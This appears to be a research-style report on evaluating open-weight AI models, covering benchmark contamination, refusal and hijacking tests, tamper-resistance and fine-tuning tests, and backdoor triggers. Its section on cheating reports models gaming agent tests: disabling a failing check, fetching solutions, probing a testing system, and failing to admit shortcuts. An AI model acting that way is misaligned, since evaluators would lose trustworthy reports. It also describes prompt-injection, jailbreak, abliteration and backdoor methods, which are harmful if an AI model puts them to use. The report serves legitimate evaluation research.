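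The comparison with GPT-5.5 is harder to dismiss, since GLM-5.2 comes close to it on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, but falls far behind on the unpublished one, PortBench. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would an unpublished test that demands more of some other skill, such as keeping a long job on track. A result in the DeepSeek V4 Pro report favours the second explanation. CAISI also tested GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, which scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as GLM-5.2. It trails GPT-5.5 by 8 points on the public test and 37 on the unpublished one. Either contamination affects American models in the same way, or PortBench separates strong models from weaker ones more sharply.

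CAISI's results don't show which explanation is right, because the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. To test for contamination more reliably, a tester could collect bugs of the same kind that programmers reported after the model's release, match them in difficulty with the old ones and see whether the model does worse on the new set. Until someone does this for GLM-5.2, the PortBench result is poor evidence that Z.ai trained the model on the answers, though it is good evidence that the model is weaker at long programming jobs than Z.ai's claim implied.

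Unpublished tests also become less reliable with use, because outsiders may see the questions. CAISI accessed the closed models through cloud services, so the questions left its own machines. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on an ARC Prize Foundation test set that the foundation calls "semi-private" because some outside companies may have seen the tasks.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI found that V4 Pro trailed by eight months, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. CAISI's estimate came from nine benchmarks in five fields, with each field weighted equally. On the six public tests of software, science and mathematics, V4 Pro was level with or close to Opus 4.6, and it was ahead on four. It was clearly behind on the other three benchmarks.

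| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

Because hacking and abstract reasoning each had only one test in this set, these three of the nine benchmarks carried half the total weight. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench or inspect the ARC tasks. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the puzzles instead of running them all. A sceptic could reasonably say that the eight-month figure depends on tests that CAISI wrote or that nobody else can check.

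CAISI replies that it committed to the benchmarks beforehand rather than picking them by their results. This answers the charge of selection, although a dated public list would have let others verify it. The ARC tasks come from an outside foundation with no stake in CAISI's conclusion, and the hacking puzzles are public. UK AISI ran a further check with different tasks and found V4 Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on short hacking tasks and weaker than Opus 4.5 on a long simulated attack. These results cover only hacking, but they also contradict DeepSeek's estimate of a lag of about two months.

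The cost comparison is easier to misread. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than that model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, and left out two benchmarks for technical reasons. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 instead, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per solved task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. CAISI's rule makes DeepSeek's price advantage look small because it removes the expensive models that many buyers would be replacing. The rule is defensible for a buyer choosing among cheap models, and CAISI published it along with the token prices, so readers can redo the comparison with another model.

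The suspicion of a political motive, which The Decoder had voiced, comes partly from how the US government presented the earlier results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said it was clear "that American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. It reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Lutnick's remarks are a reason to want the test logs, or a second laboratory's results, before relying on these measurements, though they don't make the measurements wrong. The May 2026 report on V4 Pro included no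 such statement and listed DeepSeek's lower cost among its main findings.

### How far open models trail in hacking

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models perform like the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Defenders can use this gap to prepare while the strongest hacking tools are still behind a developer's safeguards.

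The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks at four skill levels: 18 suited to a technical person without security training, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner and eight to an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at all four levels, though the match at expert level is weak evidence because it rests on only eight tasks.

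The higher figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a network of about 20 computers that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model even when it was released. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on long attacks, so the published range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits open models in general.

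Two weeks after the GLM-5.2 report, the British and American centres published a joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They tested the model while it was available only through a hosted service, days before the planned release of its weights. A test must come before the release to serve as a warning, as this one did, although the developer had already announced the release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not achieve full control of the target program on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

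CAISI's own report had given GLM-5.2 only 21.4% on the same benchmark. Because the separate runs differed by two or three points, a lead of that size is weak evidence that one model is better, though K3's lead of eight points is larger.

On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone has let it in. Ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed. The network had no defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't apply to a well-guarded company. The centres called the assessment preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they placed it on the capability scale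 using ExploitBench alone, so its estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models.

### Cheating on agent tests

A test score shows what a model can do only if the model did the task, and agents with tools can often find an easier way to score. Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, describe two ways this happens. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer during the test, such as on the internet. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. They searched CAISI's old test records with an AI tool, and people then checked each successful case the tool found.

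CAISI published examples of models taking shortcuts in tests. In a hacking puzzle, GPT-5 downloaded a written solution from the web, searched it for the secret string and submitted what it found. OpenAI's o3, asked to repair a bug, fetched the repaired code from the project's current version. GPT-4o was supposed to hang a server by exploiting a specific flaw, but instead sent it endless random data until it stopped responding. OpenAI's o4-mini was asked to fix the cause of a failing check and disabled the check.

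Models cheated successfully in 0.3% of records on the hacking benchmark Cybench, 0.3% on SWE-Bench Verified (counting both kinds of cheating), and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws. These are minimum figures because the tool could miss cases. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. The CVE-Bench rate was high partly because several models found loopholes in some tasks. Repairing those tasks removes the problem for every later test.

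Internet access during a test can affect results more than these rates suggest. NIST mentions a case in which blocking one site that hosted many benchmarks cut performance by about 15%. Keeping a benchmark out of training data doesn't stop an agent from looking up answers during the test, including answers that appeared after its training ended.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) examined both attempted and successful cheating. It defined cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't permit. An AI monitor read each run's full record. The researchers tuned the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples they had found by hand. All five models they analysed tried to cheat. The highest rate available in a news report is 14.1% of runs, for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every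 frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That is about 67 runs, based on the 475 runs per model given in Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026).

The five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the study doesn't establish how often open models cheat, but its lessons about detection still apply to them. When the researchers asked models about what they had done, the models often failed to acknowledge the shortcut, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning that models wrote while working often didn't mention it either. In one case, a model given a faulty task with no solution ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's testing system, which set off a security alert. UK AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes and knows of no undetected cheating in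 those results.

A capability score is usually read as a lower bound, because a poor set-up can only make a model look weaker. Cheating undermines that reading, since an undetected shortcut makes the model look stronger. CAISI doesn't mention a review for cheating in its GLM-5.2 report, so readers have to assume that the agent scores don't include any. A commissioning body can ask for three inexpensive precautions: restricted internet access, written rules in every task, and a search of the transcripts with human checks on the successes. NIST adds that giving an AI reviewer the intended solutions made it better at spotting unintended ones, but advises care in sharing the solutions because they could end up in training data.

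The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has built a benchmark called CheatBench to measure how often AI models cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating probability of 75% for DeepSeek. Closed models were at both ends of the list, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 11% and Grok at 78%, while Gemini scored 75%. Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of the benchmark, said that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help, so the rate an operator sees will depend partly on the prompt.

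### Refusal tests

CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each of which clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It made each request plainly and then with a jailbreak, using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. AI graders judged whether the model complied fully and counted the relevant details in its answer. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, both with and without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so some apparent successes would have been of little use to an attacker.

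The result was very different when nobody mentioned a malicious purpose. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, each of which asks for a working attack on a known flaw, and counted how many steps the model completed, up to a maximum of 300, before it or an outside filter refused. GLM-5.2 never refused. Its safeguards seem to respond more to how a request is worded than to what the work could do. Malicious requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones because security staff also write attacks to test their own systems, but an attacker can simply leave out the malicious purpose.

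CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI didn't publish the questions. The benchmark measures whether the model answers and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct, so a fluent but wrong answer still counts as a failure of the safeguards. The result is evidence about Z.ai's training, but it can't show how much the model would help somebody make a weapon.

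CAISI also tested the American models with their outside filters on, as the public uses them, but tested GLM-5.2 with no filter, as it would run on a private server. This is the right comparison for someone asking which product is easier to misuse, but a developer can't use it to determine how much of the difference comes from the training and how much from the filters.

CAISI calls its refusal results a lower bound on misuse because it measured only what an attacker can get by prompting. Someone who has the weights can also remove the refusals, for example by abliteration, which finds and suppresses the pattern inside the model that accompanies refusing. A high refusal rate in an open model is therefore useful for assessing accidental or casual misuse of unaltered copies, but it gives no assurance about a determined user.

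Other tests of open models had similar results. According to NIST, the September 2025 report found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks that the two centres set. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, mostly those that involved reverse-engineering software, but the testers got round this by asking again.

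Test results can also depend on the language used. In November 2025 CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects and found that its answers matched Chinese Communist Party positions about 26% of the time in Chinese, 7% in English, and even less often in Spanish and Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of the effect. Refusals could also vary by language, so a buyer should have them tested in the languages its users speak.

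Refusing too much also does harm. After AI models under test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company wanted AI help analysing the attack, but the guardrails of American models got in the way. It used GLM-5.2 instead, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported. The defenders needed the willingness that CAISI recorded as a weakness. A refusal test should therefore include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced an index that does this. The index combines four public tests with one by Artificial Analysis that applies common adversarial techniques. It rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

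### Hijacking tests

An agent that handles someone's email reads text written by strangers. If a message contains an instruction such as "forward the last ten invoices to this address", the agent may obey it as though it came from the user. Testers call this agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. It differs from a jailbreak in that the user is the victim.

CAISI's test, HijackEval, puts the model in a simulated office and hides attacks in artificial emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers combined four malicious tasks with these three hiding places and used 31 publicly known attacks. For each combination, they found the attack that worked best on one set of cases and then measured its success on another, because the best of 31 attacks on any one set will have succeeded partly by chance. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

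A model may score perfectly against known attacks only because its developer knew them too. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that writes an attack, observes the result and tries to improve it. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open models but fewer than the closed American models. This test used only one malicious task, one hiding place and five runs per model, but it is more realistic than the perfect score against known attacks, because a real attacker would also keep trying.

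GLM-5.2 did far better than the DeepSeek models of 2025. NIST reported that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were 12 times more likely on average than leading American models to follow planted instructions. In the simulation, the agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The two reports used different attacks and different American models, so their results show an improvement but not its size.

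### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

A private tracker that made the news on 2 December 2026 covers some of the same topics for many more models. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open models did worst. The tracker's site, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, lists 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan, the AI security company behind the tracker, writes the tests and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. It gathers attacks from public competitions, in which it has paid participants more than $1 million.

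Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that hijacking through planted instructions succeeded 94.3% of the time against NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 2.3% against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. In 25 cheating scenarios run on 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, but two of the highest rates also belonged to closed models, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The claim that open models are less safe fits the hijacking results but not the cheating results, so buyers should look up the particular model and risk.

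Gray Swan reports some of its results as the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4%. Even at that low rate, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures and a model may resist every version of the same trick, but a rate per attempt should still be read alongside the number of attempts an attacker can make. A hosting company can reduce that number by closing suspicious accounts, but nobody can limit attempts on a downloaded copy.

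NVIDIA, which makes Nemotron, helped to introduce 12 of the 17 tests. Nemotron's poor result is some evidence against favouritism, but a company that helps to write a private test may know what kinds of question to expect. Gray Swan publishes its methods, an independence policy and a log of corrections. As with PortBench, outsiders can read how the test works but can't rerun it on the original questions.

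## Testing the model after modification

A good result for a released model does not carry over to altered copies of it. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them, not because it lacked the knowledge. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that a copy OpenAI's researchers had trained further beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

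Removing an open model's refusals takes few resources, and Casper and colleagues note that people have already published thousands of text models altered to remove them. Attackers can also make a model more capable by training it on specialist material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to make such changes, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers. Fine-tuning by well-meaning users is a smaller worry, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that standard tests often miss the accidental damage it does to safety training.

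### What a failed attempt shows

The claim that no one can obtain a dangerous ability from a model means that, after any possible modification, the model would score below the dangerous level on a test of that ability. A tester can try only some modifications, and the best one anyone could make would score at least as high as the best one tried. One score at or above the dangerous level refutes the claim, but if every score stays below it, the tester knows only that those methods, with that effort and budget, were not enough.

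Testing a modified model gives a lower bound on the worst case. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.ai instead write in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary tests. That is true only if the tester is at least as good at modifying models as any attacker. If a tester with better staff, equipment and data than the attacker fails to make the model unsafe, that is good evidence that the attacker would fail too, but a weaker team may still find a method that the tester missed.

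Testing a model under more modifications does not produce a margin of error, because attackers do not choose their methods at random. They look for one that works, and others can then copy it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for testing open models under malicious fine-tuning but says that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

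### Designing the test

Nobody can test every modification, so the tester has to choose a narrower claim, starting with who the attacker is. Concordia AI and Z.ai distinguish ordinary users, who don't alter weights, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced groups comparable to a model's developer. These groups can't be assessed separately, because a professional team can alter a model once and publish the copy for ordinary users to download. So the test should assume the strongest attacker who might plausibly share the modified model.

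For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed this attacker could not build a similar model from scratch. Some people who might alter the model do not fit this description. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. The start-up would mean no harm, but it could release a more capable model than the test accounted for.

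The test budget should cover staff time and data as well as computing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $4.2 million, which a budget in the millions might cover. The assumption that the attacker couldn't build such a model therefore depends more on their lack of expertise than on their lack of money. The budget should also state how many attempts the altered model gets at each task, since an attacker can often try again.

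The tester's data should be at least as good as the attacker's. Wallace and colleagues combined public and internal biology questions with laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find errors inserted by another model. They note that a novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of this material. To avoid contamination in the hacking test, they trained the model on 264 puzzles from student and other competitions, kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test, and blocked websites that contained solutions.

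Testing only one kind of modification may miss another that is easier to carry out. Casper and colleagues report that research on resistance to tampering has focused on fine-tuning and neglected changes such as merging, pruning and quantisation. A safeguard that withstands one attack may fail against another, and small choices such as the learning rate can determine whether an attack succeeds. To test gpt-oss, OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. For hacking, it also tried training gpt-oss on a stronger model's solutions and letting it choose among several possible next steps, but no such addition raised scores by more than four percentage points.

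To interpret the modified model's scores, the tester needs to compare them with at least those of the unaltered model, other open models and the best closed models. Ideally, the tester would modify the other open models in the same way. OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to do this, so its study underestimates what attackers could get from those models.

Finally, the tester should decide in advance when to stop training and what score would count as dangerous. As with token limits, a fixed number of training steps is a poor stopping point if the score is still rising. It is better to continue until several more rounds bring no improvement on a separate set of questions. OpenAI used such a set, the hacking benchmark Cybench, to decide when to stop its cyber training.

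### Results for gpt-oss

OpenAI made one version of gpt-oss-120b that rarely refused, one trained for biology and one trained for hacking. The biology version could search the web. The table compares its results with those of human experts, OpenAI's closed model o3, and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss and the experts | Altered gpt-oss and o3 | Altered gpt-oss and the open models |
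|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for a group's most common answers | Between the two | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
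| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested the altered model on four more benchmarks. On average, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. That conclusion depends heavily on the two tests that require finding errors in protocols. METR observed that o3, which OpenAI considered close to High, had already beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests used earlier, all but ProtocolQA. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins, chosen because they measure skills an attacker would need.

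The hacking version scored slightly higher than the original on the professional puzzles, but by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there was no hidden ability for the training to uncover. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as losing time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

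Repeated attempts could still make the model more useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts per puzzle. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts without being noticed, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method instead of repeating the training. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments, so OpenAI considered it more productive for outsiders to look for gaps in its method and evidence. The reviewers received a draft of the paper, details of the training data and records of tests on an altered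 version of another OpenAI model, o4-mini. They could also question the researchers.

METR could recommend only improvements to the tests or to elicitation that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI acted on 11 of the three reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 marked as most urgent.

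Some of these proposals improved the study considerably. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, added training data on protocol errors and reported how often a model failed because it refused. It rejected a proposal to let models make several attempts in every test and choose the best, because it expected little gain.

METR's main remaining objection concerned what score would place a model in the High danger category. When METR first asked, OpenAI replied that the decision was "a holistic process" based on several kinds of evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore compare the published scores with those of experts and other models, but they can't check how OpenAI got from the scores to its conclusion.

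The review supports the claim that OpenAI's method was reasonable. It is weaker evidence that nobody else could do better, because no outside team tried to modify gpt-oss. SecureBio independently measured the modified model, but OpenAI had modified it. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its published review. METR says this process did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI made it remove a comparison between the draft and the final paper.

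OpenAI's practical reason for not having the work repeated was strongest before the release. Since the weights became public in August 2025, any government centre with enough computing power and specialist staff could have run its own modification test, which would show how much OpenAI's result depended on the company's methods.

### Wording the result as a cost

In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b further in mid-2025, using its own reinforcement-learning software, web search and specific biology data. The altered model remained below the expert score on both tests of finding errors in protocols. The study does not show that the model cannot be made dangerous.

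Ideally, the statement would also give the amount of data, GPU-hours, staff time and number of training runs. Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether the model withstood an expensive attempt or a fairly cheap one. The budget in the millions is what OpenAI assumed an attacker would have, not necessarily what the experiment cost. OpenAI left estimates of attackers' costs for later work.

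Counting training steps is not a reliable way to measure how hard a model is to modify. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Data may be harder to obtain than computing power, but they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

Such findings become less reliable over time even though the weights don't change, because computing gets cheaper, researchers publish better training methods, and newer models can write training examples for older ones. OpenAI used solutions from a predecessor of o3 in one of its attempts to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability. Better agent software can also raise a model's performance without further training, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was simple.

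The comparison models become outdated even faster. No model in the 2025 study completed any of the simulated attacks unaided, but by July 2026 the open model Kimi K3 had finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a report in which GLM-5.3, another open model, produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, starting from security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. It is still true that gpt-oss was below the frontier of August 2025, but that is little help in judging the danger from open models a year later.

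A modification report should give its date and list the events that should prompt a new test. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend that developers retest after any material change to the training data, training methods, model design, tools or form of release. For a model that is already public, the list should include a much better modification method, a large new set of relevant training data, and a derivative that beats the best score in the report.

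### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Developers can try to make models harder to modify, a property called tamper resistance. Most methods add protections after the main training, when the model has already learned the dangerous material. Their inventors often report resistance to thousands of examples of hostile training. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. Examples and steps are different units, but the pattern is a good reason for someone other than the inventor to test a defence.

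Another approach is to stop the model from learning the material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the text in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms on a list of biological keywords. It kept documents with fewer than two matches, which made up more than 90% of the data.
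2. A small language model, trained on documents labelled by experts and by another AI model, read the rest and decided which ones to remove.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the keyword search flagged, about 8% of the main training data. Even with the second stage, filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models were substantially resistant to as many as 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of biological text. They were more than ten times as resistant as the comparison models, whose protections were added after training. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities.

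These results are the best evidence so far that developers can build lasting protection into open weights, but they have limits. The models were far smaller than the leading open models, and the researchers did not train them to compete with the best of their own size. The main measure was a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, which is a stand-in for the ability to make them. Even the extra 300 million tokens were less than 0.1% of the 550 billion in the original training, so a determined attacker could train the models on much more data.

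Filtering also can't stop a model from using a dangerous document that someone gives it. Circuit breaking, one of the added protections, helped by disrupting the model's internal processing of harmful text. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

Wallace and colleagues obtained a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered the model's training data for hazardous biological material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To test the effect of halving this text, the researchers trained gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, to stop refusing requests, and then compared them. The two models performed about equally well on general tests, and gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general performance would predict.

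The two findings are compatible because the experiments tested different things. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all the text they could identify on the subject, while OpenAI's comparison involved datasets it had only reduced. When a fact appears in many documents, a model may well still learn it after half of them are removed. The *Deep Ignorance* comparison is also cleaner, because its models shared a design and differed mainly in their data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini are different products.

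A developer's statement that it filtered the training data is not by itself evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering, which makes results hard to compare. An assessor should ask for those details and then try to teach the model the missing material. The assessor should also test the model with relevant documents provided, because a user with a search engine would have them.

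### How many developers test altered copies

Few developers of open models report testing them with hostile fine-tuning before release. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported this. Others may have run such tests without publishing them, but buyers and governments can't rely on results they haven't seen.

The review by Paskov and colleagues, which the research institute RAND published in May 2026, points to a similar gap. It covers models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and only one of the 37 model families met all four recommended practices. Paskov and colleagues call these practices "proportional evaluation". They argue that existing methods, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights.

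Government evaluations have not filled the gap in testing modified models. CAISI left GLM-5.2's safety training in place when it measured the model's abilities, so its results apply to the published weights, not to modified copies that attackers could make.

Some developers now accept the need for modification tests in principle. The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI calls worst-case testing with hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. It also recommends releasing models in stages and gives Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example. Selected security partners tested that model first, other users then received access through Z.ai's servers, and Z.ai published the weights last. A staged release gives outsiders time to test modified versions while the developer can still withhold the weights. To run these tests, the partners need either the weights or a way to have the developer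 train altered versions for them.

### Marginal risk

A modification test may show that an open model could help an attacker, but the attacker may already have access to the same help elsewhere. The marginal risk of a release is the danger it adds beyond that posed by tools people can already get. If an equally capable open model is available, withholding a new one does little to stop attackers and deprives researchers and defenders of a useful tool.

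OpenAI argued that gpt-oss added little to the danger already posed by open models. It compared an altered version of gpt-oss with existing open models that had not been altered, and on most biology tests at least one of them came close to the altered gpt-oss. Leaving the other models unaltered made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so that choice probably doesn't explain OpenAI's finding.

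OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main open model for comparison, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally ahead of it. Before OpenAI had finished, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. These releases reduced the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, although the model itself was no less capable.

Benchmark scores also may not measure everything a release adds. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single 80 GB GPU. A model that matches a larger model's scores but runs on cheaper equipment makes the same ability available to more people. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use and ease of fine-tuning among the factors their comparison left out.

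A more serious objection is that small increases accumulate, and a rule that limits only the increase from each release does not limit their total. If a rule allows any release that scores no more than three points above the best existing open model, ten developers in turn could each release a model three points better than the last. Every release would pass, but together they would raise the best available score by 30 points.

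Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend regularly reviewing whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold. Özcan and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, who they say should publish the weights only with credible evidence that the risks can be managed.

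Marginal risk is still a reasonable guide to what one release changes, provided there is also a fixed limit. An assessor can report how the model compares with the best open models available at the time and with a set of models or human scores that stays the same from year to year. The fixed comparison would reveal a gradual rise in scores, but it can restrain releases only if the developer or a government has said publicly what score is too high.

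## Searching for hidden behaviour and checking claims about training

Tests of ability, refusal and modification measure behaviour that the tester knows how to ask for. They are likely to miss a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a certain topic.

People other than the developer can also plant a backdoor, either by adding poisoned documents to the training data or by fine-tuning a clean model and publishing the altered copy. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution in different countries, which gives any one person more chances to introduce harmful behaviour.

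Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide malware in a model's files so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model. Malware scanners can find such code, so a tester should run one before loading anything. However, these scanners can't find a backdoor in the model's weights, because the weights are only numbers.

### Why ordinary testing misses a trigger

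For *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A user who asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito gets the answer Lima. Backdoored copies of these models agree with the wrong suggestion when the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question. The trigger works nearly every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%.

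The model splits this trigger into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, so four random tokens have a one in 49,152⁴ chance of matching it, or about one in 5.8 × 10¹⁸. A prompt of 100 random tokens has 97 places where the trigger could start, so a million such prompts have about one chance in 60 billion of including it. Realistic prompts are more likely to include the trigger, but a tester could still easily miss it. If it occurs in one ordinary prompt in ten million, a tester who sends 10,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of including it, and would need to send about 30 million for a 95% chance.

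Testers often don't need to find a backdoor's exact trigger. Microsoft found that part of a trigger frequently works, and that in some models a single token is enough. If one particular token is enough, about 1,500 prompts of 100 random tokens give a 95% chance of including it. The tester still has to ask a question that reveals the hidden behaviour, since a backdoor that weakens computer code won't show in an answer about geography. An attacker can also train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

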